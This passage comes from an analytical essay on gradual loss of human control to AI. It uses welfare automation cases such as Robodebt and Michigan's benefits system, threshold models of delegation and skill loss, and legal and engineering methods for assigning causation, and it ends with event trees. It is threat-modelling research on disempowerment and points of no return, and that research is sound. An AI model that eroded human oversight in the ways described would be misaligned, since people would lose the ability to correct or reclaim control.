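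Service did not return to its earlier level after Michigan's agency restored human review. Between January 2020 and December 2022, the agency closed almost all of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. But it still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open, and it had not paid claims in nearly 80% of them. Human review was not the only cause of the backlog, because the pandemic had brought a flood of claims. Still, the case shows how hard it can be to return to human review when the volume has grown.

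Changing the conditions that led to Robodebt may be harder than switching it off. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments automate welfare in harmful ways.

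In the other four cases people never went back to the old arrangement, but nobody tried to and found it impossible. These cases are therefore only weak evidence of whether a society that wanted control back could get it. A landlord could still put an operator back in a lift, though most tenants would see no reason to pay for one. A third crew member would be harder to restore, because an aircraft built for two may have no position for him.

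### Where general-purpose AI may differ

Each of these machines did one job or a fixed set of jobs, and somebody had to install it. A general-purpose AI system can take on a new task when an employee types a different request, with no purchase, regulator or union involved. If AI spreads this way, fewer transfers of control will resemble the 1963 award and more will resemble the lift conversions, but there will be no builder's invoice to date each one.

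The same system can also move between advising and deciding. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists uses that range from gathering facts and guiding an official through the law to recommending a decision or making it. Robodebt's software had a fixed role within that range. But an office could use a single AI model for all of these tasks, and gradually go from taking its advice to letting it decide, as the manager who stopped reading job applications did.

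Mistakes may be harder to prove in systems that learn from data. Murray and colleagues point out that Robodebt's calculation was comparatively simple, which made its harms predictable from the start. A recipient with payslips could show exactly where the calculation went wrong. Systems that learn from data behave less predictably, and a person refused a benefit by one might have no single faulty step to point to. Both reversals depended on people being able to prove errors, so such a system could stay in use for longer.

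In most of the historical cases, people were also still available to take over. The driver stayed on the train after the fireman left, and two pilots stayed in the cockpit. When Michigan abandoned full automation, it could put officials back on the cases. If AI took over the same work in every agency at once, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, an agency that wanted human review back might find few people who had ever done it.

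However, AI could make it easier to date when human review stopped mattering, even if nobody had decided that it should. Michigan could calculate its 93% error rate partly because it could identify the cases that the computer had decided alone. Nobody kept comparable records of who pressed the buttons in New York's lifts. An office that uses AI could log whether an official opened each file before signing and how often she changed the result. Those logs could show the month in which her review stopped making a difference.

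## Is there a point of no return, and would anyone decide to cross it?

A point of no return is the state beyond which people can't regain lost control by ordinary means. Michigan and Australia restored human review of benefit cases within a few years, while people who knew the old methods were still available. After twenty years, they might not have found anyone who knew those methods. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as permanent, which implies that such a point exists. Defenders of event-based models might see this as support for their view, because passing a point sounds like an event.

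### Why some choices weigh more than others

In political science, *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which economic, cultural and organisational constraints on political action loosen. Powerful people have more options than usual, and their choices have larger consequences. Afterwards, institutions settle and become hard to change. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia, 2016) calls the decisions of important actors in such periods "causally decisive".

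Suppose a country writes a new constitution after a war, and its assembly votes on whether AI may issue court judgments. If courts then organise themselves around the result for fifty years, the vote was a distinct decision that made a difference, as the decision side claims.

The theory defines critical junctures as the periods when decisions matter most, so it doesn't show how often control is lost through decisions made in such periods. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that many scholars use the term casually, and that studies of whole countries often explain a change by earlier conditions instead of by what people decided at the time. They recommend asking what would have followed if the people in charge had chosen differently. They also acknowledge drift, layering and conversion as other ways institutions change.

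Path dependence can make early steps matter more, even if nobody chose them. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls could end up almost anywhere, but in any one trial it gradually settles.

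The expected final share of red starts at 50%. The first draw leaves the urn either two-thirds or one-third red, which moves that expectation up or down by about 17 percentage points. The hundredth draw moves it by less than one point. If each agency that adopts AI makes adoption cheaper for the next, the first few agencies could similarly matter a great deal, whether they adopted AI by careful choice or by accident.

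The urn has no point of no return, because changing the mix just gets harder with every draw. Pierson uses Margaret Levi's definition of path dependence, which requires only that a path become very hard to reverse. Levi compares this to climbing a tree, where climbers tend to stay on the branch they started on but can still clamber to another. For disempowerment to be permanent, reversing it would have to be more than very hard.

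### A threshold without a special decision

An invented equation shows how a threshold could arise:

dH/dt = H(H(1 − H) − d)

Here *H* is human control, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *d* is the pressure to delegate. The left side is the speed at which control changes. Multiplied out, the right side is *H*²(1 − *H*) − *dH*. The first term is recovery, in which people use the control they have to regain more, as when experienced officials train new ones. The second term is the loss caused by the pressure to delegate. Control can hold steady above zero only where the two terms are equal, which happens when *H*(1 − *H*) = *d*. Since *H*(1 − *H*) is never more than 0.25, a steady state of high control exists only while *d* is at most 0.25.

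Suppose the pressure rises in steps of 0.02, perhaps because one agency after another automates its work, and control has time to settle after each step:

| Steps taken | Pressure *d* | Where control comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 0.26 | 0 |

The twelfth and thirteenth steps look alike when they happen, because each adds 0.02 to the pressure and control at first falls by 2% per unit of time. But control levels off at 0.60 after the twelfth step and keeps falling after the thirteenth. The thirteenth is the kind of trigger that Kagan argued must exist, though the agency that took it did the same thing as the other twelve.

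Somebody who measured control closely might get a warning from how slowly it recovers. Recovering half of a small accidental loss takes about 0.7 units of time after the first step and about 6 after the twelfth. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and it can precede the collapse of an ecosystem.

The thirteenth step isn't irreversible straight away. Control takes about 32 units of time to fall from 0.60 to 0.40, and if the agency takes its step back before then, control returns to 0.60. After that, undoing one step is no longer enough:

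| Pressure cut back to | Control recovers if it is still above | Time available after the thirteenth step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (one step undone) | 0.40 | 32 |
| 0.20 (three steps undone) | 0.28 | 42 |
| 0.16 (five steps undone) | 0.20 | 46 |
| 0.09 (more than eight undone) | 0.10 | 52 |

Once control has fallen to 0.1, it recovers only if *d* drops below 0.09, although control was stable at *d* = 0.24 while *d* was rising. The point of no return therefore depends on how much pressure a society can remove by ordinary means. A society that can undo only one step passes that point when control falls below 0.40, even if nobody does anything that day.

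All of this depends on the shape of the recovery term. If recovery were *H*(1 − *H*) instead of *H*²(1 − *H*), control would settle at 1 − *d*. The twelfth step would leave it at 0.76 and the thirteenth at 0.74, with no collapse between them, and control could recover from 0.1 at any pressure below 0.9. Both equations assume that pressure erodes control and that people rebuild it. They differ in how much rebuilding weakens when little control is left, which somebody would have to measure.

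### The enrichment paradox

A more detailed model deals with skill, one of the things people need to keep control. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, three electrical engineers in South Korea, describe human skill *H* and the share of tasks people delegate, *D*, with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill they have lost completely. In the second, people delegate more when the AI's ability *K* exceeds their own and when others around them delegate (D̄ is the average level of delegation). The "paradox" is that a better AI can leave people less capable.

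Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with *K* between 0.50 and 0.99. Average skill ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. They put the critical level at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, and it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings.

The equations have no threshold at 0.85. A skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable for every *K* below 1, and one that starts with skill 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks keeps nearly all its skill. The simulated people started with skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10%. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random variation that tips people into dependence. The starting point probably contributes too, because an AI with *K* of 0.85 is better than most of these people at the beginning.

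To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four professional tests by human experts' scores. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 and GPT-4 averaged 0.86, so on this reading the world crossed the threshold when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI decided to release the model, but that was hardly a decision about whether people should keep their skills. It is also doubtful that the threshold was crossed then, because a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result brings its average down to 0.83, and Park and colleagues say that test scores may overstate what a model can do at work.

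### Does the data support the threshold?

In the main empirical test, Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 mathematics results from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' abilities. The results covered 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and internet adoption served as a stand-in for delegation. The model explained 94.6% of the variation with three adjustable numbers. Fitting a separate straight line to each country explained 98.1% but required thirty, so the model scored better on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

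This supports at most the first equation. The researchers took delegation from the internet data instead of predicting it, so the fit used neither the second equation nor *K*. A good fit therefore can't show that skill collapses when *K* reaches 0.85. Internet use is also a distant proxy for delegating work to AI, and school results fell for other reasons as well, including the pandemic.

The other evidence comes from studies of skill loss. Doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected precancerous growths 21% less often when they worked without it. Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate to match each of these results, so no results are left to test the model. They call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" until long-term studies test it.

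### Is the lost skill really irrecoverable?

Park and colleagues claim that after delegating for a decade, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They argue that learning requires existing skill, so people who have lost nearly all of it learn extremely slowly. If ε were zero and skill reached exactly zero, it would stay there forever. But that follows directly from the assumption, and in the equations skill only approaches zero.

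The claim about centuries doesn't follow from the paper's usual settings, where α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. If people start fully skilled and delegate everything for 100 units of time, skill falls to 0.05. If they then stop using AI, skill returns to 0.5 after about 55 units and to 0.9 after just under 100, about as long as the loss took. For a recovery from zero skill, the paper gives 78 units in one place and about 2,000 in another. Solving the equation for a rise from zero to 0.5 gives about 92. The 2,000 figure is how long full recovery would take if people never learned faster than they do at the very start.

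People in this model get trapped because of the second equation. Once the AI is better than they are, they keep delegating, so they never get the practice that would restore their skill. A government that could make everyone stop delegating would restore it, but people would have to do without the better tool for a long time.

A milder policy helps less. With *K* at 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, although less than a third of full skill remains. Requiring people to do two-fifths of their tasks without AI raises final skill to 0.528.

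### Thresholds that nobody has measured

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions. Beyond it, rebuilding human expertise to compete with AI that already works well would take more investment than a sensible institution could justify. No decision marks the threshold, because the institution could still rebuild but would have good reason every year not to.

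Sahoo doesn't give the threshold a value and lists finding one as a research question. Yet he estimates that institutions would reach it in 15 to 20 years, or in 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. The date depends on which threshold is chosen. At his middle rates, an institution that delegates everything and leaves its own capacity unused loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, so it would have less than half left after four years and less than a tenth after thirteen.

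His equation can't identify a point of no return because it doesn't allow capacity to recover. Whether capacity starts at 90% or 5%, it can only fall or stay level, so no level separates losses an institution could reverse from losses it couldn't.

Sahoo suggests five signs to watch, such as how often people challenge an AI's recommendations and how long policy experts stay in their jobs, but he measures none of them. He offers one historical case, US federal spending on prevention and planning, which he says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. He also puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent more than $2.5 trillion that year. Even if the figures were accurate, a budget that stayed low wouldn't show that nobody could have raised it.

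Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define a crossing by who makes the consequential decisions. They multiply the number of decisions a system makes by their average impact, how widely they take effect, and the share that nobody outside the system can really reverse. By their definition, effective control has passed to an AI when its product exceeds that of every human institution and it has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

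Suppose the strongest human institution scores 900, and an AI makes 800 decisions a week with an impact of 1, each in two places, half of them irreversible in practice. The AI scores 800. If its workload rises to 1,000 decisions a week, it scores 1,000 and crosses the point of no return, though only the number of cases has changed. Somebody must have given the AI authority over something important earlier, and that was probably a decision event. Shu and Wei would therefore bar AI from all irreversible decisions. They report no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone would compare the "impact" of a court ruling with that of a bank transfer.

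### Would people push back in time?

Jedlička would object that these models, like the gradual scenarios he criticises, leave out resistance. We can add it to the invented equation by assuming that people who lose control protest and vote for restrictions, which reduces the pressure to delegate by 0.1 × (1 − *H*). The threshold then moves from 0.25 to just over 0.30, and the collapse comes at the sixteenth step instead of the thirteenth. If resistance is three times as strong, control survives the thirteenth step and can recover from any level above zero.

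The objection therefore succeeds if resistance stays strong as people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as people lose their bargaining power. In the equation, resistance that fades along with control would delay the collapse but would not make it easier to recover from a very low level of control.

There is little evidence that people can rebuild skills they have lost. Park and colleagues support their account of recovery with an experiment in which students who got hints from an AI tutor, instead of answers, did as well in later exams as students without AI. But the hints prevented a loss rather than reversing one. US aviation regulators advise pilots to fly by hand more often, which is also mainly a way to prevent loss. Following the colonoscopy doctors through several months without AI would be a better test of recovery.

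There is more evidence about lost powers, including the return of human review in Michigan and Australia. Maerz and colleagues counted 680 episodes of political change, including movements towards democracy, so populations have gained power over governments as well as lost it. These cases show that people can regain lost power while governments depend on them, as these governments did, but gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which that dependence ends.

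### An event that may be nobody's decision

If a threshold exists, crossing it is an event with a date, even if people can only work out the date years later. An analyst could put "control falls below 0.40" in an event tree. This supports the view that loss of control breaks down into decisions less than it seems to, because a decision also requires somebody who acts and could have done otherwise. In the invented equation, the last act came 32 units of time before the crossing and looked like the twelve acts before it.

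A threshold makes some choices matter more. Suppose two countries take the same thirteen steps and each later undoes one. The first undoes its step after 30 units of time and returns to 0.60, while the second waits until 34 and loses control entirely. The first country's decision was as consequential as any at a critical juncture, but its leaders had no unusual freedom, since the pressure to delegate was at its highest. They may also never have learned that they had avoided losing control.

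The countries' lists of acts would be identical except for one date, and an analyst could see why that date mattered only by knowing how much control was left. This supports those who want to model a condition. It also gives those who focus on decisions a goal, because an institution can tie a decision to a measurement. Suppose a law required a vote on undoing the latest step whenever measured control fell below 0.50. In the invented case, legislators would have to vote about 14 units after the thirteenth step, and undoing it would still work for about 17 more.

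## How much of the risk belongs to each step?

If a law forces a vote when human control gets low, legislators still have to choose which step to undo. They would presumably want to undo the one that did most of the damage, and an assessor with money for only one safeguard would want to know in advance which step that would be. Both need a way to work out how much of the loss of control each step causes.

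Courts mostly start from the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the difference claim applied to one act after the event. The test gives strange results when people take more steps than were needed to produce the outcome.

Suppose the benefits office can no longer decide a week's claims without AI. Its director had signed orders for AI-run appeals (A), unsigned payments (B) and unsigned refusals (C). All three contributed, but any two would have been enough. Without A, the office would still have become dependent on AI because of B and C. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so no order passes the test, although the office would have stayed independent if she had signed none of them.

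Philosophers call this overdetermination. The standard legal example is two fires, each large enough to burn down a house, that merge and destroy it. Under the but-for test, neither fire was a cause. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that such cases are not rare and that almost everyone regards both fires as causes. They name Friedrich Toepel as almost the only scholar who insists that neither was.

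Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "the office lost its independence through three orders", every order becomes necessary. Wright and Puppe object that describing the harm this way assumes the answer. One could use the same method to prove that a victim's hat contributed to his injury, by describing the harm as an injury to a man in a hat.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

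The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker test in 1959. Richard Wright developed it in 1985 and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act passes if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without that act.

In the benefits office, A and B together were enough, but B alone was not, so A passes the test. The analyst may leave C out of the set even though the director signed it. B and C pass for the same reason. Wright and Puppe give the example of a motion that needs two votes and gets three, in which each vote is a cause of its passing.

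The orders might also combine differently. Perhaps hearing appeals keeps officials in practice on the hardest cases, so the office becomes dependent only if AI runs the appeals and also handles either payments or refusals unsigned. Dependence then requires A and either B or C. If the director signs all three orders, only A passes the but-for test, but all three pass NESS, because A and B together are sufficient, as are A and C. NESS therefore identifies every contributor but cannot show that A mattered more.

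In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern objects instead that NESS never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern replies that she would die either way, so adding that condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient.

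Wright and Puppe's version of the test requires every stage of the causal process to have actually happened. Poison that never took effect fails the test, even if it would certainly have killed the victim. To apply this version to the benefits office, an analyst would have to trace how unsigned payments wore down the officials' ability to work alone, and a file of signed orders doesn't contain that information.

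### Causes inside a model

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, wanted a definition that leaves less to interpretation. They study actual causation, meaning whether a particular event caused a particular outcome, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The analyst first lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. An event then counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it once the analyst fixes certain other variables. Most of the argument since 2001 has been about which variables the analyst may fix, and at what values.

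*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the latest version, which lets the analyst hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not invent new ones. In the earlier example, the director's order for unsigned payments fails the but-for test because her successor would have signed it if she had refused. But she did sign, so no successor had to. If the analyst holds fixed that no successor signed and removes her order, officials go on signing payments, so her order is a cause. The argument that a refuser only gets replaced can therefore be completely right about what refusing would have achieved, even though the person who didn't refuse still caused the loss.

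When any two of the three orders suffice, no single order is a cause under the 2015 definition, but each pair is, because removing two orders would have saved the office. Each order is then "part of a cause". Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each order would be a cause by itself. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. In practice, the definitions often agree. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style test and the Halpern–Pearl definition agree, and those conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

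The choice of model can matter more than the choice of definition. Halpern takes a pollution case from Wright in which 14 units of effluent are enough to cause an injury. One company discharges 15 units and another discharges 13. In a model where the first company could discharge only 15 units or none, the second company's discharge is not a cause. If the first company could also have discharged 4 units, the second company's discharge is a cause, because 4 units alone are not enough to cause the injury but 4 and 13 together are. Similarly, whether one of the director's orders counts as a cause can depend on whether she could have issued a milder version of another order.

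Halpern also describes a refinement, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, that takes account of what is normal. People rarely name oxygen as a cause of a forest fire, because oxygen is always there, but they do name a dropped match. The refinement fits how people talk, but it works poorly for gradual change. If every benefits office pays small claims without a signature ten years from now, an analyst who looks for unusual acts will leave unsigned payment off the list of causes because it has become normal.

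### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to rank causes. They count the smallest number of other facts, *N*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act in question:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*N* + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five of his voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining six became decisive, so each voter's responsibility for the victory is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive and has responsibility 1. At 1001–0, each voter's responsibility is only 1/501.

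If any two of the director's three orders are enough, withdrawing one makes each of the other two decisive, so every order has responsibility 1/2. If the outcome requires A and either B or C, then A has responsibility 1, and B and C have 1/2 each.

These figures add up to 1.5 in the first arrangement, 2 in the second and 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a whole. Halpern warns that degree of responsibility doesn't behave like a probability, and he admits the definition is naive. He mentions an alternative that halves the figure for every change needed, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. The facts of the election give no reason to prefer either formula.

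There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's original formula matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people played a triangle-counting game and then assigned responsibility for the result. The formula predicted their answers better than a simple but-for model did. Halpern cites later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways an act could become decisive. Both findings concern how people assign responsibility after the event, not whether the formula could predict what removing a player would do.

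An assessor who is unsure how the orders combine can average over the possibilities. If she thinks the two arrangements are equally likely, A's expected responsibility is 3/4 and B's is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame, and it depends on whose beliefs the assessor uses. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the rest have none, but if nobody knows whose rifle it is, each has blame 1/10. A director who had no idea that her orders could combine might have almost no blame if the assessor uses the director's own beliefs, but a good deal if the assessor uses what the director should have known.

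### Shares that add up

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among everyone who helped to produce it. The analyst imagines the orders arriving one at a time, in every possible sequence, and gives each sequence to the order that tips the office into dependence. If A is necessary together with B or C, the six sequences come out like this:

| Sequence | Order that tips the office |
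|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A tips the office in four of the six sequences, so its share is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. If any two orders are enough, the second to arrive always tips the office. Each order comes second in two of the six sequences, so each gets 1/3.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply this method to American tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs. One of their examples has the same structure as the first arrangement. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain and it goes over the edge, though the weight of any two would have been enough. They argue that someone can contribute to a harm without being a necessary cause of it. They suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for cases where one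 wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and wants the others to pay their share.

The four methods give these answers for the benefits office when the director signs all three orders:

| | Any two orders suffice | A is necessary, with B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the but-for test | None | A only |
| Passes NESS | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | A 1, B 1/2, C 1/2 |
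| Shapley share | 1/3 each | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 |

The Shapley value is an average that weights all possible sequences equally, though the office went through only one of them. If the director signed B, then C, then A, her last order tipped the office, yet B and C still get a sixth each. That seems fair only as a way of dividing a bill, since B and C helped create the conditions in which A had its effect.

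The shares also become hard to use when there are many contributors. In the earlier example, people lose control if at least 60 of the 100 firms delegate. If 90 do, each of those 90 has a responsibility of 1/31 and a Shapley share of 1/90, although no single firm's refusal would have changed the outcome.

### What blocking a step would achieve

Nuclear analysts ask the more practical question of how much the total risk would change if a particular failure became more or less likely. They answer it with importance measures. Because they calculate these before anything has happened, they need probabilities as well as a list of the combinations of failures that cause harm.

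Suppose that control is lost if and only if the director signs A and at least one of B and C. Over the next five years, she will sign A with probability 0.2 and B and C with probability 0.9 each, independently. The chance that she signs at least one of B and C is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, so the total risk is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198.

Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the risk if a step is certain minus the risk if it is impossible. Analysts also calculate what share of today's risk would disappear if somebody blocked the step:

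| | A | B (and likewise C) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the director is certain to sign | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Risk if she cannot sign | 0 | 0.18 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Share of risk removed by blocking it | 100% | About 9% |

An assessor with one safeguard should put it on A. A also has the largest Shapley share, but the shares don't show how much risk each safeguard would remove. B's share is about 17%, yet blocking B removes only 9% of the risk. Nor can the reductions from blocking single steps be added together. Blocking B or C alone removes 9% of the risk, but blocking both removes all of it.

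The difference can be much larger. Suppose the probability that the director signs C is 0.1 instead of 0.9. Total risk falls slightly, to 0.182, but blocking B now cuts that risk by 89%, because C is unlikely to replace B. B's Shapley share is still 1/6 and its responsibility is still 1/2, because both calculations start from the case where the director signed everything. They divide up a harm that has already happened and don't account for how likely another step was to replace a missing one.

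Importance measures contain some of that information, but they assume that everything else stays the same after the assessor intervenes. A director who is forbidden to let the AI pay claims unsigned might then be certain to let it refuse them unsigned. In the original example, that would raise the risk slightly, from 0.198 to 0.20. If the backlog of payments also raised the chance that she hands appeals to the AI from 0.2 to 0.3, the risk would reach 0.30. Responses like these are likely where competition or a shortage of money drives all three orders, and an assessor who ignores them will overestimate how much her safeguard reduces the risk.

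### How courts share out cumulative harm

Judges have to decide cases even when nobody can say who caused what, and their solutions show the trade-offs involved. Some keep the ordinary test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a dealer who had sold heroin to a man who died with several drugs in his body. The experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin, so the US Supreme Court refused to apply the longer sentence for a sale that results in death. A court that treated AI this way would hardly ever find that anyone had caused a loss of control, because each seller or buyer could argue that the others would have brought it about anyway.

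Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, gets worse with each exposure to asbestos, so a British court can divide the damages roughly by how long each employer exposed the worker. Mesothelioma, a cancer, does not get steadily worse with the dose, and doctors could not establish whose fibres had caused it. Under the but-for test, a man exposed by three employers would have lost against all three. The House of Lords made an exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), allowing such workers to claim against any employer who had materially increased their risk.

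The Lords thus stopped requiring proof that the employer had caused the disease. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, they decided that an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament quickly changed the law so that each responsible employer again owed a mesothelioma victim the full amount. The medical evidence was the same under both rules, but they differed in who would bear the loss if one of the employers had gone out of business.

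Market-share liability goes further. Doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women, and many years later it harmed some of their daughters. By then, few of the daughters could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court made each manufacturer pay in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 30% of sales would pay 30% of every claim, so over 1,000 equal claims it would pay for about as much harm as it probably caused.

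The drawback was losing the link between a company and a particular victim. Wright and Puppe, who describe the scheme as second-best justice, note that the court would not let a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that its pills had not harmed the woman who was suing. Excusing such companies would have upset the proportions for everybody else.

The scheme also shows that a company's share of the blame can differ from the share of harm its absence would have prevented. If the company with 30% of the market had never sold DES, pharmacists would probably have filled most of those prescriptions with a rival's version. The company could fairly owe 30% of the damages even if its absence would have spared very few women. A regulator could similarly charge AI vendors according to how many official decisions their systems make. That might be a fair way to pay for retraining officials, but the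 percentages would not show how many decisions would return to people if one vendor left the market.

Courts sometimes accept that a contribution is real but cannot be measured. In *Paroline v. United States*, also from 2014, the Supreme Court held that a man who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse owed the victim compensation, although many others had the images too and her losses would have been much the same without him. The court described causation tests looser than but-for as "a kind of legal fiction or construct". It told judges to consider the defendant's relative role in causing her losses but gave them no formula for doing so.

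Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, thinks American courts have become too ready to do without the ordinary but-for test. Many ask instead whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and he warns that this can make people liable for conduct that was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it. Each of the director's three orders fits that description when any two suffice. Wright and Puppe defend liability in such cases, but they also dislike the phrase "substantial factor" because it labels a conclusion without explaining it.

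They would have courts ask first whether the act contributed to the harm, and then whether the victim would almost certainly have been just as badly off without it, for reasons that were nobody's fault. A yes to the second question can limit what the wrongdoer owes. A risk model for AI also needs to separate these questions, since an assessor looking for a safeguard mostly cares about the second. Even the law still divides responsibility only roughly. In *Causation and Legal Responsibility* (2025), Wright argues that no existing apportionment rule fully compares the parties' responsibility.

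### Which sets of steps suffice?

The methods differ a good deal in how much an analyst has to know:

| Method | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|
| But-for test | What would have happened without this one step |
| NESS | Which sets of steps suffice, and what counts as sufficient |
| Actual causation | The relevant variables and how each depends on the others |
| Degree of responsibility | The same, and which changes to the facts are reasonable to imagine |
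| Shapley value | The outcome of every combination of steps |
| Importance measures | Which combinations suffice, and how likely each step is |

Engineers can identify the sufficient sets for a reactor's cooling system from its plans, and they can test the pipes and valves. There are no such plans for the way an economy, a state and a culture depend on people, because nobody designed it. With three orders, a researcher could in principle find offices that had tried each of the eight combinations. The thirty changes in the earlier example, ten in each sector, have more than a billion combinations, and there are only about 200 countries to compare.

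A wrong guess about which sets of orders suffice can reverse the advice. Keep the probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, but suppose that any two orders are enough. The total risk is then 0.846, and most of it comes from B and C occurring together. An assessor who assumed that A was necessary would block A, expecting to remove all the risk, but would remove only about 4% of it, even with every probability right. Blocking B would remove about 79%.

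It may also become harder to trace an outcome to anyone's act. Shu and Wei argue that as AI makes more decisions and each one spreads further, the chance of tracing a consequential action to a human decision-maker falls towards zero. Their proof assumes that traceability shrinks in proportion to the number of routes an action could have taken, which is close to assuming the result. Good logs could keep an action traceable however many routes there were, but they would record who approved the action, not whether the outcome depended on that approval.

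Halpern illustrates how models can differ with the case of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. Most people would blame the drinking, but a road engineer might blame the sharp bend, and a politician might blame the law that lets 18-year-olds drink. Halpern considers this flexibility an advantage, since each of them can learn something different from the same death. But it makes it harder to say how much of a loss of control consists of decisions. Suppose the benefits office becomes dependent on AI only if AI runs the appeals, AI pays claims without a signature, and most of the experienced staff have left. An analyst who treats the departures as background, like the oxygen in a fire, will give each of the director's two orders a Shapley share of 1/2. If she counts the departures too, each order's share drops to 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 goes to resignations by people who were not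 deciding anything about AI.

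## What does an event tree capture, and what does it miss?

An analyst who treats the resignations as background can model the benefits office as an event tree with four forks. The initiating event is the first stage of automation, in which the AI drafts decisions for officials to sign. At each fork, the director either signs a further order within five years or doesn't. The orders cover batch signing, unsigned payments, unsigned refusals and AI-run appeals. Suppose the office becomes unable to work without AI only if she signs all four.

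The probabilities that follow are illustrative. If each order has a probability of 0.5 and the director decides on each one independently, the path to dependence has a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. Even this crude tree is useful. It shows that refusing any one order would keep the office independent, and the analyst can't draw it without working out what the director might sign and what she could do instead.

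### When one pressure drives every order

The director's decisions are probably not independent, because the ministry funds offices by the number of claims they close. Suppose that pressure from the ministry is as likely to be high as low over the five years. Under high pressure she signs each order with probability 0.9, and under low pressure with probability 0.1. Each order still has an average probability of 0.5, but the chance that she signs all four is now

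½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 0.33

which is five times as high. The average number of orders she signs is two in both cases, but the outcomes are spread very differently:

| Orders signed | Independent decisions | One shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 33% |
| One | 25% | 15% |
| Two | 38% | 5% |
| Three | 25% | 15% |
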